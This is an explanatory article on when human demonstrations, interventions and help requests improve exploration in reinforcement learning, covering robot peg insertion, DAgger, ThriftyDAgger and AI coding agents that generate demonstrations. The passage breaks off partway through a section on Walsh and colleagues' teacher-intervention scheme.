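# Human-guided exploration in reinforcement learning: when demonstrations help most

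## Reinforcement learning, exploration and the forms of human input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In supervised learning, a teacher supplies the correct answer for every example, but a reinforcement learning agent has to find out which actions lead to reward by trying them. It therefore learns only from what it happens to try, and if it never succeeds, it has no successful attempts to learn from. In human-guided exploration, a person steers these attempts by performing the task, taking over partway through, suggesting an action or judging results. This help takes time, and the person may pass on gaps in their own knowledge.

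### A robot, a peg and one reward

Vecerik, Hester and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards*, simulated a robot arm that has to put a peg in a socket. The task contains every part of a reinforcement learning problem. At each step the arm is in a *state*, which here means the positions, velocities and torques of its joints and the location of the peg and socket. The agent picks an *action*, a velocity for each joint, using its *policy*, the rule that maps states to actions. The *reward* is 10 if the peg comes within a small tolerance of its place in the socket, which also ends the attempt, and 0 at every other step. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the current policy and lasts at most five seconds, or about 30 actions.

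The *value* of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 10 that is 25 steps away is worth about 7.8 now. The agent's *critic* estimates these values. Training moves its estimate for each action towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so the effect of one successful insertion spreads backwards from the bottom of the hole to the opening and then to the approach. The agent draws its training batches from a *replay buffer* of past steps, so it can use a single success in many updates.

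All of this depends on having a success to store. The peg task has a *sparse reward*, one that comes only after a long run of correct actions, so most attempts receive no reward. Before the first insertion, every reward in the buffer is zero, and the critic cannot learn which movements are better. Engineers can add a hand-made reward that grows as the peg nears its goal, but this takes careful tuning. When Vecerik and colleagues tried a simple distance reward, the arm settled against the outside of the socket and never explored around the opening.

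### Exploring without help

An agent *exploits* when it takes the action that has yielded the most reward so far. It *explores* when it tries actions whose results it does not yet know, to find better behaviour. A step spent on one is unavailable for the other. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that sees only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions, while one that keeps gathering information gives up reward.

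The simplest way to explore is to act at random some of the time, or to add noise to the chosen action. This works when there are few states, but the odds of success fall quickly as tasks get longer. If a task required ten correct moves in a row, each in one of four directions, random choice would succeed about once in a million attempts. The same problem occurs with real robots. In a peg-insertion experiment in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models* (2020), the researchers tried to make learning easier by fixing the arm's starting pose and reducing the penalty when the arm held the peg above the hole. TD3, a standard algorithm, still failed to discover the goal area inside the holder.

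Directed methods use what the agent has already seen. A *novelty bonus* adds a small reward for unfamiliar states or actions. *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a bonus of β/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and β is a constant. By the hundredth visit, the bonus has fallen to a tenth of its first size. The formula reflects a broader principle, *optimism* about the unknown, under which the agent treats an untested action as good until experience shows otherwise. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that this helps even when the unknown region turns out to be poor, because the agent has at least removed a large uncertainty, whereas random action wastes steps on moves that bring neither reward nor knowledge.

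These bonuses have limits. *#Exploration* (2016) notes that modern neural-network agents must visit a new state before they can receive the bonus for it, so the bonus cannot guide the earliest exploration. Bonuses also change what the agent is maximising. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the resulting risks, including worse final policies and the "noisy-TV problem", in which an agent keeps returning to a source of endless random change, such as a screen of static, because it always looks new. In the peg example, the arm can take up an enormous number of unfamiliar poses above the table. Very few lead into the hole, and visit counts do not single those out, although a person can see where the hole is.

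### What a person can give

The fullest form of help is a *demonstration*, a complete run of the task by a person, recorded for the agent to learn from. It supplies the states on the way to success, an action for each, and the reward at the end. Demonstrations can be quick to collect. Vecerik and colleagues collected 100 per task by guiding an arm by hand, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. But Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, expect that covering all the conditions a rally car meets could take long hours of driving. Demonstrating also takes concentration and skill, so Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, place it among the more demanding kinds of feedback. A smooth demonstration doesn't show how to recover from a mistake, since a good demonstrator makes few.

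In an *intervention*, a person watches the agent work, takes over partway through a run, and then hands control back. Spencer and colleagues infer that the agent's behaviour is probably good enough while the person leaves it alone, and that a takeover marks the current state as bad and shows how to get out of it. Their driving agent learned to avoid collisions from a few hundred samples of expert control, which is about one minute of driving. This doesn't include the time the person spent watching, which takes more of their time in practice.

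*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) learns separately from when and how a person corrects the agent. *RLIF* (2023) uses only the timing, penalizing the step just before a person takes over. But people time takeovers less precisely than that rule assumes. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated arm and found that the single action before a takeover was hardly worse than the actions people let pass. The corrections also scored below ordinary human demonstrations. With eight participants, the effect sizes are uncertain, but the results are a good reason to treat an intervention as a hint about where to explore and to be wary of imitating it.

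*Advice* is a smaller input still, a single action that a teacher suggests for the agent's current state. According to *Action Advising with Advice Imitation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), teacher and student need only a common set of actions and some way to communicate. Research on advice usually gives the teacher, often another program, a fixed budget of suggestions, as *Teaching on a Budget in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does, so the difficulty is in using them well. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Feedback-based Exploration*, by Scholten, Wout and colleagues (2019), the person provides even less, indicating only the direction in which an action should change, and the agent works out by how much. Although each suggestion takes little effort, a stream of them may be demanding. Spencer and colleagues argue that sporadic requests in real time burden people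 more than uninterrupted control does, because people are sensitive to delay and timing.

Finally, a person can *compare* two stretches of behaviour and pick the better one, as in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). The agent then fits a reward function to these choices. The usual model makes the probability of preferring a stretch proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so the person should prefer a stretch with one more unit of reward about 73% of the time. Comparisons require little from the person, who can judge outcomes directly, as *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) observes. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) notes the common assumption that people also find comparisons easier than numerical scores.

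Comparisons have a serious weakness for exploration because they cover only behaviour that already exists. A person can say which of two failed insertions came closer, which may help, but the answer doesn't show the robot how to succeed. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A comparison offers two options, while a demonstration is chosen from every path the robot could have taken, so it rules out far more. Demonstrations also take more human effort. The survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025) observes that corrections and demonstrations carry more direct information about the policy but increase the reliance on human supervision.

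### Copying and its errors

*Behaviour cloning* copies demonstrations by using supervised learning to train a policy to predict the person's action from the state, with no reward and no exploration. But small errors add up over a run. If the policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps, independently each time, its chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

A mistake does little harm if the policy corrects it, for example by re-centring a peg that has drifted a millimetre to the left. But the demonstrator kept the peg centred, so the recordings contain no off-centre pegs, and the 1% error rate applied only to states like those in the recordings. In other states the policy errs more often, and those errors take it even further from the recorded states.

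*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound on how much worse a policy that imitates an expert can do than the expert. If a run has T steps, each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy has an error rate of ε on states the expert visits, its total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. This is because there are T chances to make a first mistake, each with probability around ε, and each mistake can spoil up to T remaining steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is the highest total cost possible in a run of that length, so it guarantees nothing.

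Their remedy, *DAgger* (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects the expert's answers in the states where the learner actually ends up:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Run that policy and keep the states it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. Add the labels to all earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and repeat from step 2.

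The excess cost now grows as uTε, where ε is the error rate on the learner's own states and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The improvement depends on u being small. A person can re-centre a tilted peg in a step or two, so u is close to 1, and the bound for 100 steps at a 1% error rate falls from 100 to about 1. If the peg has rolled off the table, nobody can recover, so u is as large as the number of steps left and the bound is again quadratic in T.

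DAgger is hard on the expert, who has to label every state the learner visits, including many that a competent driver or operator would never enter. Spencer and colleagues add that in live use the expert gives commands without feeling their effect, and so labels late and overcorrects. Interventions are partly meant to keep DAgger's benefit while letting the expert act normally.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain cloning can also keep error growth linear in the length of the run. The result holds if training uses the logarithmic loss (which penalises the policy for giving the expert's action a low probability), the expert always acts the same way in the same state, the policy class can represent the expert, and one set of parameters serves all time steps. If the total reward also has a fixed range, the error bound does not depend on the length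 of the run.

That is encouraging mainly for discrete actions, such as moves in a game or words in a text. A robot's actions are continuous, and Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that for some such tasks, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert grows exponentially with the length of the run. This is worse than the quadratic bound, and it happens even when the physical system damps out disturbances. In their simulation of such a task, sending no commands eventually beat every learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time, or that sample from a richer distribution of actions, did better than plain cloning. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also avoid the problem.

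These are worst cases, and actual tasks vary widely. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, found that cloning succeeded in 95% of attempts at pressing a cable into a clip but only 29% at inserting a memory card. Reinforcement learning, which combined a comparable amount of human data with practice, reached 100% on both. The comparison does not isolate compounding error as the cause, but it suggests that demonstrations are more useful as a starting point for practice than as something only to copy.

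### Three kinds of edge case

People often want to spend demonstrations on *edge cases*, the situations in which ordinary behaviour fails. The term covers at least three different problems.

A set of demonstrations can easily miss rare situations. Suppose one socket in a thousand has a burr on its rim. An agent that practises long enough will encounter one, but a set of 100 ordinary demonstrations has about a 90% chance of including none. To make sure the demonstrations cover this case, someone has to find a socket with a burr or make one deliberately.

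Other situations are common for an expert but out of reach for a beginner. For example, every successful insertion passes through the socket opening, but the robot arm that Vecerik and colleagues trained with a distance-based reward never explored there. In such cases, more unaided practice may not help much, but a little human input can help a lot. On a simulated clip-insertion task with sparse reward, their method learned from a single demonstration.

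The last kind is a situation that the agent cannot tell from an ordinary one. For example, two sockets may look identical to the camera even though one is blocked halfway down. The correct actions differ, but the agent's input is the same, so it has no reason to hesitate or ask for help. Extra demonstrations will not resolve the ambiguity, because they pair the same image with two different actions. The agent needs another source of information, such as a force sensor or a person who knows about the blockage.

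Anyone who plans to train an agent with human help has to decide when to ask for it and what to demonstrate, and consider how the demonstrations may distort what the agent learns. Timing matters because a robot can keep training long after a person's attention runs out. The choice of what to demonstrate depends on which kind of edge case is causing the failures. Distortion is easier to overlook. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, the trained policies often ended up with different actions from the ones people had supplied, with values at least as high. If a person always grasps the peg from the left, the demonstrations contain no information about grasping it from the right, even if the right suits the robot better.

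## Testing whether exploration is what holds the agent back

Human help with exploration is useful only when the agent cannot find success by itself in a reasonable time. If the agent fails for another reason, such as a badly designed reward, demonstrations may do nothing or hide the fault. So before collecting demonstrations, it makes sense to estimate how long unaided search would take and to rule out the other causes.

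### A lock with 20 switches

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each of which can be up or down. Only one setting opens it, and a wrong setting doesn't reveal how many switches were right. There are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) settings, so an agent that tries them at random needs about a million attempts on average. Avoiding settings that have already failed only halves that number. A teacher who knows the right setting can demonstrate it in 20 moves. At five seconds an attempt, the longest a rollout lasts in the peg task, a million attempts would take about two months. Each extra switch doubles the agent's time but adds only one move to the teacher's demonstration. *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post, makes the general point that a novice may memorise a sequence after one demonstration, while finding it by accident takes experience exponential in its length.

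The calculation assumes that the lock gives no feedback on individual switches. If each switch clicked when it reached the right position, the agent could set them one at a time and finish within a few dozen moves. Most real tasks fall between these two cases. For example, many different movements will put a peg in a socket, and the arm can sense its own position. So the length of a task alone does not determine how hard the search is.

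In *Learning from Demonstration without Demonstrations*, Blau, Morere and Francis (2021) mapped the expected reward of a policy with only two parameters on a sparse-reward version of Mountain Car, a standard test problem. The map was flat where small changes to the policy made no difference to the reward. Training had no slope to follow there, so the parameters wandered at random. When training began where the map sloped, the same algorithm converged. This suggests that a demonstration helps by moving the policy off the flat region, after which ordinary training can take over.

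### What a teacher's demonstration guarantees

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent with a teacher needs to explore deliberately. They were responding to algorithms such as E³, which steer a system towards states whose behaviour the agent cannot yet predict. E³'s running time is guaranteed to grow only polynomially with the number of states, but this helps little with the lock, which has a million states. On a helicopter, the unfamiliar states include crashes. Abbeel and Ng's first crash happened while a human pilot was exploring by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, until the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

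Their alternative is a loop:

1. The teacher performs the task several times. Record the states and actions, and average the total reward.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, to all the data so far.
3. Compute a policy that is close to optimal in that model.
4. Run the policy on the real system and record what happens.
5. If its average reward is close enough to the teacher's, stop. Otherwise, add the new recordings to the data and return to step 2.

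The agent never takes an action just to learn from it, because each policy is its best current attempt at the task. Abbeel and Ng prove that, even so, with probability at least 1 − δ the final policy π satisfies U(π) ≥ U(π_T) − α, where U is the expected total reward of a run, π_T is the teacher's policy and α is a tolerance chosen in advance. The required numbers of passes through the loop, teacher runs and test runs grow at most polynomially in 1/α, 1/δ, the length of a run, the largest reward and the size of the system.

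The proof uses a bound on the error in a model's estimate of a policy's total reward. Suppose the model's transition probabilities are off by at most ε on some set of states and actions, and the policy strays outside that set in at most a fraction η of runs. If a run has H steps with rewards of at most R, the estimate is wrong by at most H²εR + ηHR. The teacher's recordings make the model accurate where the teacher goes, so its estimate for the teacher's policy is accurate. The new policy is the best one in the model, so its estimated reward is at least as high as the teacher's, up to a small optimisation error. If it then does clearly worse than the teacher on the real system, its estimate was too high, and by the bound the policy must often reach states and actions that the model predicts badly. The failed runs supply the data that the model lacks. Each state and action needs only a limited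 number of visits before the model predicts it well, so the number of failures is also limited.

The theorem assumes that the agent knows the reward function but not the dynamics. The system must either have finitely many states and actions or have a next state that is a linear function of the action and known features of the current state, plus random noise. The agent must also be able to compute a near-optimal policy for its model, which is hard in large problems.

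The theorem is also not useful for deciding how many demonstrations to collect. For a toy system with ten states, two actions, ten-step runs and rewards of at most 1 per step, the proof's sufficient condition for coming within 1 of the teacher's total reward with 90% probability is about 16 trillion teacher runs. That is a worst-case figure, and one demonstration was enough for Vecerik and colleagues' clip-insertion task.

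Abbeel and Ng observe in a footnote that the teacher need not be good, which is more useful in practice. The proof requires only that the first model be accurate for at least one good policy, so even bad demonstrations will do if they cover the good parts of the state space. However, the proof only guarantees performance close to the teacher's. The loop may return something better, but it ends as soon as the agent roughly matches the teacher, and nothing in it makes the agent look for a different, better method. Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011) later combined this kind of loop with autonomous exploration.

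### The test

The simplest test is to count how often the current policy earns any reward. If n independent rollouts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 1,000 failures put it below 0.3%. Whether a low success rate is a problem depends on how many rollouts the agent can run. If one rollout in 10,000 succeeds, a simulator that can run ten million will produce about 1,000 successes, which is plenty to learn from. A physical robot with time for only 500 rollouts has about a 5% chance of succeeding even once.

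The rollouts need the same random variation in actions as the agent uses in training, and they should come from several training runs with different random seeds. On sparse-reward tasks, Blau and colleagues found that a few seeds reached success early by luck while others took a long time or never improved, so a single run can make exploration look easier or harder than it usually is. In some cases, exploration is clearly what holds the agent back. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020) gave a simulated robot arm a reward only for placing an object on a particular shelf. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found no reward in a billion frames. Language models can have the same difficulty, since a problem provides no training signal when every sampled answer to it is wrong.

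Low success can also come from a time limit that is too tight. In *Encore* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote robot-control programs after studying human demonstrations. In a tic-tac-toe task, one program copied the demonstrators' pauses between turns, ran out of steps and succeeded in only 5 of 50 episodes. A program based on still images from the same demonstrations succeeded in 21. The obvious changes to try there would be a longer limit or shorter pauses. If quadrupling the limit still produces no reward, slowness is probably not the cause.

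Where a simulator allows it, the next check is to start the agent close to the goal. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), three demonstration-based methods learned to finish simulated assembly tasks from near the goal but failed from the normal start, where the arm first has to reach and grasp the part. This pattern suggests that the reward and the agent's inputs are adequate, at least for the last stretch, and that the agent isn't reaching that stretch. It doesn't prove this, because the paper's own method also made progress only near the goal when trained with too few parallel simulated environments, and adding more solved the problem. Too little training can therefore look like an exploration failure, so it helps to check whether the range of successful starting points is still growing.

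If the agent fails even when it starts near the goal, something other than exploration is more likely to be at fault. You can check the reward by comparing the total for one known success with the total for the behaviour the agent has settled into. Vecerik and colleagues' distance reward was faulty because it kept the arm against the outside of the socket. You can check the representation by training the policy to copy a successful run and seeing whether it can repeat that run from the same start. If it cannot, its inputs or its network may lack something the task needs.

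Sometimes an agent fails because it doesn't know the goal. Kang and colleagues gave coding agents instructions such as "Build a tower using the wooden blocks and wooden boards", but the benchmark rewarded one particular structure. Without demonstrations, an agent worked out how to handle the blocks and then wrote that "the target structure is not known". More exploration would not have revealed the target, because the agents never saw the success signal, but a picture or a better instruction might have.

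### Finding success without a person

Even when exploration is the obstacle, the first success doesn't have to come from a human. Most alternatives rely on returning instantly to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulator but not in the physical world.

Blau and colleagues used a planner to discover demonstrations. Their method, P2D2, grows a tree of visited states. At each step it picks a random point in the state space, finds the nearest state in the tree, resets the simulator to that state and tries a random action. Once a branch reaches the goal, the path becomes a demonstration for the agent to copy and then improve on. If a solution exists and the dynamics are smooth enough, the probability of failing to find one within k steps is at most ae⁻ᵇᵏ, where a and b depend on the task. This guarantee weakens as the number of state dimensions grows, because b shrinks. On three tasks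 with known solutions, agents that started from these paths were worse at first than agents that started from expert demonstrations, but caught up before training converged. Blau and colleagues say the method would need extra knowledge about the problem to be practical for Atari games.

Ecoffet and colleagues' Go-Explore did make progress on those games. It keeps an archive of the situations it has visited, grouping similar ones together, and repeatedly restores a promising one and acts at random from there. Its best paths then replace human demonstrations in a second training phase, which makes the policy robust to small random disturbances. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are sparse, the trained policy averaged 43,791 points, compared with 4,753 for an average human and 11,618 for the best earlier algorithm. On the shelf task where PPO found nothing, the final policies succeeded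 in 99% of trials. That task did require human knowledge to define which situations count as different, such as whether the gripper is holding the object. A variant of Go-Explore works without restoring states, but it takes longer because it has to carry out all the actions that lead back to each one.

Robotics researchers also use varied resets. Yin and colleagues' OmniReset, from 2026, starts training runs from four kinds of state: the arm reaching for the part, touching it, holding it in the air, and holding or touching it near its final position. The user specifies the part, the goal and the workspace, and a program generates the rest. On the harder versions of the tasks, OmniReset far outperformed the three methods that had 100 demonstrations each. Yin and colleagues then trained a camera-based policy on 80,000 successful simulated runs and moved it to a physical robot without further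 training. The robot inserted a peg in 85% of attempts, screwed in a table leg in 56% and inserted a drawer in 15%. Cloning 100 real demonstrations gave a success rate of about 2% on each task, but the comparison is uneven because cloning had far less data. OmniReset handles one rigid object at a time and depends on a program that proposes workable grasps, which can fail on complicated shapes. It is not yet known whether the method extends to two arms or to many-fingered hands.

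Other agents practise inside a *world model*, a neural network that learns to predict the result of each action. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) introduced the third version of one such agent, Dreamer, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, and had it look for diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*. Finding a diamond involves a chain of 12 items and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer agent they trained found one within 100 million steps, with no human data. That is nearly 1,400 hours of play at the game's normal speed, though training took nine days on one graphics processor. They used a modified setting for breaking blocks, because an agent that samples its actions at random has trouble holding a key down.

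That much trial and error is acceptable in a game, where death only means a restart. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, point out that it is often infeasible on physical robots, because someone has to keep a half-trained policy safe, reset the scene and supply rewards in real time. Their agent, Dreamer 4, therefore never practises in the game itself. It learns a world model from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and trains inside that model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of hour-long episodes, more than any of the methods that only copied the recordings. Avoiding live exploration in the newer system meant returning to human data, in large amounts.

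### AI agents as demonstrators

By late 2026, AI coding agents could produce robot demonstrations themselves. In *DemoFoundry*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on GPT-6 Astra a picture of a scene, a description of the robot and cameras, and an instruction. The agent rebuilt the scene in a physics simulator and wrote a program for the task. The program ran with the objects in different places, and a video model turned the successful runs into realistic footage. Wang and colleagues trained policies on these demonstrations and tested them on a physical two-armed robot, with 30 trials on each of three tasks. One policy succeeded in 60% of trials when trained on 50 generated demonstrations per task, and in 62% when trained on 50 human ones. With 200 generated demonstrations, it reached 86%.

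They estimate that writing the program costs about $9 per task and each demonstration costs $0.765, compared with $2.42 for a person operating the robot remotely, so generating demonstrations is cheaper overall when a task needs six or more. The estimate leaves out the cost of training the video model, which learned from 1,884 pairs of real and simulated videos drawn from existing robot recordings, so people had already done some of the work. The method also needs a simulator that models contact accurately and an agent that can solve the task in it, since a program that never succeeds generates no demonstrations.

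Kang and colleagues tested when such agents still need human help. On LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, programs written with three human demonstrations succeeded in 96.3% of episodes, compared with 94.9% for programs written with none. On ten tasks from RoboDojo, a benchmark for two-armed robots whose instructions often leave out the goal or the method, programs scored 95 out of 450 with demonstrations and 0 without.

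A more revealing case was a bottom drawer whose handle was too close to the face for a normal grip. Without demonstrations, the agent wrote 33 versions of its program, concluded that the robot could not engage the handle, and scored 0 out of 50. Another agent had seen people open the middle drawer by pressing down on the handle while pulling. It did the same on the bottom drawer and scored 50 out of 50. An agent's long run of failures is therefore weak evidence that a task is impossible. In a separate comparison of eight tasks with drawers, a stove and a microwave, a demonstration was necessary only for the bottom drawer, where the gripper closed on air and gave no sign of what was wrong. A normal grip failed on the microwave too, but the door visibly forced the gripper open, and the agent worked out a hook by itself.

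Demonstrations did not always help. On a task of moving a plate to the top of a cabinet, the agent with demonstrations stopped after 11 versions and scored 0 out of 50, while the agent without them continued to 23 versions and scored 50 out of 50.

*RAPID* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate approach that keeps the human's part small. A person gives a single visual demonstration, and a coding agent uses it to work out a testable goal, a set of basic actions and a practice environment. Agents that write a control program in one pass, without trying it out, tend to rely on people in another way, since their performance often depends on perception, motion-planning and grasping functions that the user has to provide (*SimEX*, 2026).

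### Comparing human minutes with machine steps

If a rollout costs r and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs r/p on average. A human demonstration is cheaper when its cost, h, is less than r/p. If h is $2.42, based on Wang and colleagues' estimate, and a simulated rollout costs a hundredth of a cent, the agent is cheaper as long as it succeeds more than once in about 24,000 attempts. If a rollout on a physical robot costs 50 cents in wear and supervision, the agent has to succeed more than about one time in five to be cheaper. Human help can therefore be worth its cost on hardware but not in simulation, even for the same task. The million attempts at the lock would take two months on one robot, but about nine minutes in 10,000 simulated copies running in parallel.

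The comparison is rough, since p usually rises after the first few successes and a smooth human run may teach more than a lucky accident. It is good enough for a first decision:

1. Run the current policy from several seeds and count the rollouts that earn any reward. If the rate is rising and the budget allows, keep training.
2. If successes are rare or absent, lengthen the time limit, start some runs near the goal and score a known success with the reward function. Fix any fault in the limit, the reward or the inputs first.
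3. If exploration is still the obstacle and a faithful simulator can return to earlier states, try varied starts, a planner or a coding agent before asking people for demonstrations.
4. If there is no such simulator, or those methods fail, estimate r/p. After n failures and no successes, p is probably below 3/n, so use rn/3 as a low estimate of the cost. If it is more than h, collect a few demonstrations.
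5. Train on them, measure p again, and stop asking for more once the agent's own successes cost less than the person's.

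## What requests triggered by uncertainty catch and miss

If human help is worth the effort, someone has to decide when to give it. A person can do this by watching every rollout, but that is tiring with one robot and hardly possible with a fleet. Alternatively, the agent can request help through a *trigger*, a rule for when to call the person in. Many triggers use *uncertainty*, the agent's estimate of how little it has learned about a state or action. These triggers miss some gaps in the agent's learning because the estimate doesn't reflect them.

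### From disagreement to a request

A neural network gives an action for any state, including states unlike anything in its training data, and the action alone doesn't reveal how much evidence lies behind it. To estimate uncertainty, many methods train several copies of the policy and measure how much they disagree:

1. Train each copy on the demonstrations, starting from different random weights or using a different random sample of the data.
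2. In each new state, compute every copy's action and the variance between them.
3. If the variance is above a threshold, request help. Otherwise, carry out the policy's action.
4. While the person is in control, record their actions and compare them with what the policy would have done.
5. Hand control back when the two are close enough, and retrain the copies on the enlarged data.

Suppose five copies each output a speed for one joint of a robot arm. In a familiar state they might output 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, with a variance of 0.0002. In an unfamiliar state they might output −0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, with a variance of about 0.2. With a variance threshold of 0.01, only the unfamiliar state would trigger a request. The data forces the copies to give similar outputs near the recorded states but not further away, where their outputs tend to diverge.

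Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, combined this variance check, which they call the doubt rule, with a discrepancy rule that compares the copies' average action with the expert's. The learner acts only if it passes both checks. The discrepancy rule needs the expert's action, so the method does more to protect the system than to save the expert's time.

In their experiments, the doubt rule worked better than the discrepancy rule. On a simulated pendulum, they set both rules to approve the same number of states. The doubt rule approved states close to the recorded ones. The discrepancy rule also approved scattered states, some of them dangerous, where the learner matched the expert by chance. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule produced better policies for the same loss of performance during training.

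Menda and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses familiarity as a proxy for safety. This proxy fails at bottlenecks, where even the expert must pass close to danger. A robot may have seen many pegs at the edge of a hole and still lack the precision to insert one. The copies of its policy may agree there, and the doubt rule then allows an error of any size.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) added a measure of risk to deal with bottlenecks. It trained a critic to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach the goal from its current state, and defined risk as one minus that estimate. The robot requests help if either novelty (the variance between copies) or risk is too high. Training the critic requires some way to recognise success, which pure copying doesn't need.

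The user of ThriftyDAgger sets a budget instead of choosing thresholds for novelty and risk. With a budget of 1%, each threshold is the 99th percentile of that measure over the states the robot has visited. Since either novelty or risk can trigger a request, the total can exceed the budget. In one test, novelty caused requests on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%. The robot takes control back only when its proposed action is close to the person's and its risk is below the median. This rule is stricter than the one for requesting help, so control doesn't switch back and forth.

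In a simulated task, a robot had to pick up a ring and thread it over a peg. After training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 when a person had chosen when to step in and 24 for behaviour cloning. Removing either the novelty or the risk criterion reduced successes to 49. However, the full method used about 44 human control actions per successful training episode, compared with 8 for the version without risk, so some of the difference may come from the amount of data rather than better timing.

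The benefit was clearer when people had something else to do. Ten participants supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average, and participants found 33 pairs. With the next-best trigger, the robots completed 5.1 tasks and participants found 21 pairs. When participants watched all three robots themselves instead of playing the game, the robots still completed only 5.1 tasks.

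### Asking for help in a task with rewards

EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger train the policy to copy a person. In *active Q-learning with demonstrations*, the agent also learns from reward, so it can outperform its teacher. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* (Chen, Tangkaratt and colleagues, 2018) used a network with ten output heads, each acting as a copy of the critic that estimates the value of every available action.

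Chen and colleagues measure uncertainty by converting each head's values into action probabilities and calculating how far these distributions diverge. Counting how many heads prefer each action would be a poor measure because it ignores how much the choice matters. Suppose that in one state, one head values two actions at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. In a second state, the first head values the actions at 0.5 and 0.4, and the other at 0.4 and 0.5. The heads disagree about the best action in both states, but a wrong choice would matter little in the second. On Chen and colleagues' measure, the first state is about 90 times as uncertain as the second.

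The agent requests help when its current uncertainty ranks high enough among its recent steps. A fixed threshold would be hard to choose because the typical level of uncertainty changes during training. After each request, the expert takes five consecutive actions, and then the agent resumes control. Chen and colleagues also tested a version that learns how much random noise to add to the weights of its final layer and uses the resulting variance as its measure of uncertainty.

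With the ten heads, the median agent without help needed 57,000 steps to solve Acrobot, which involves swinging up a two-link arm. It needed 31,000 steps when it requested help at random times and 25,000 when it requested help under uncertainty, so most of the improvement came from having help at all. The noisy version gave mixed results. In Lunar Lander, which involves landing a spacecraft, it needed 47,500 steps with requests under uncertainty and 160,000 with random requests. In Mountain Car, it needed more steps with requests under uncertainty (230,000) than with random requests (170,000). The experts were imperfect neural networks, and the agents they helped generally ended up scoring higher than the experts.

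### Options the agent wrongly rules out

In these experiments the agent could recognize when it didn't know something. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, 2011) studies what happens when an agent cannot. Its argument depends on the difference between making no prediction and making a false one.

Suppose an agent plans with a model that predicts what its actions do, and the model can output "I don't know" for some actions. If the planner assumes these actions will have good outcomes, the agent tries them and collects the missing data. An agent that can recognise gaps in its model this way may not need a person to fill them.

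Suppose the model predicts, with low uncertainty, that an action will fail, but that action is the only way to succeed. The planner avoids the action, so the agent collects no evidence against the prediction, however long it practices. Because the uncertainty is low, a trigger based on it does not request a demonstration, even though one would help by showing the action working.

Learners would be safer if they always either answered correctly or admitted ignorance. Theorists call such a learner KWIK, for "knows what it knows", if it admits ignorance only a limited number of times. A *mistake-bound* learner always answers but makes only a limited number of errors. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) explains that a KWIK learner becomes mistake-bound if it guesses whenever it would have said "I don't know". The reverse does not always work. Some problems have a mistake-bound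 learner but no KWIK learner, so an agent that learns them efficiently has to risk being confidently wrong.

#### When the teacher steps in

Walsh and colleagues let the teacher detect this kind of error by comparing two numbers. V_T is the return (total reward) that the teacher's policy earns on average, and U_A is the return that the student predicts for its own plan. Each episode runs as follows:

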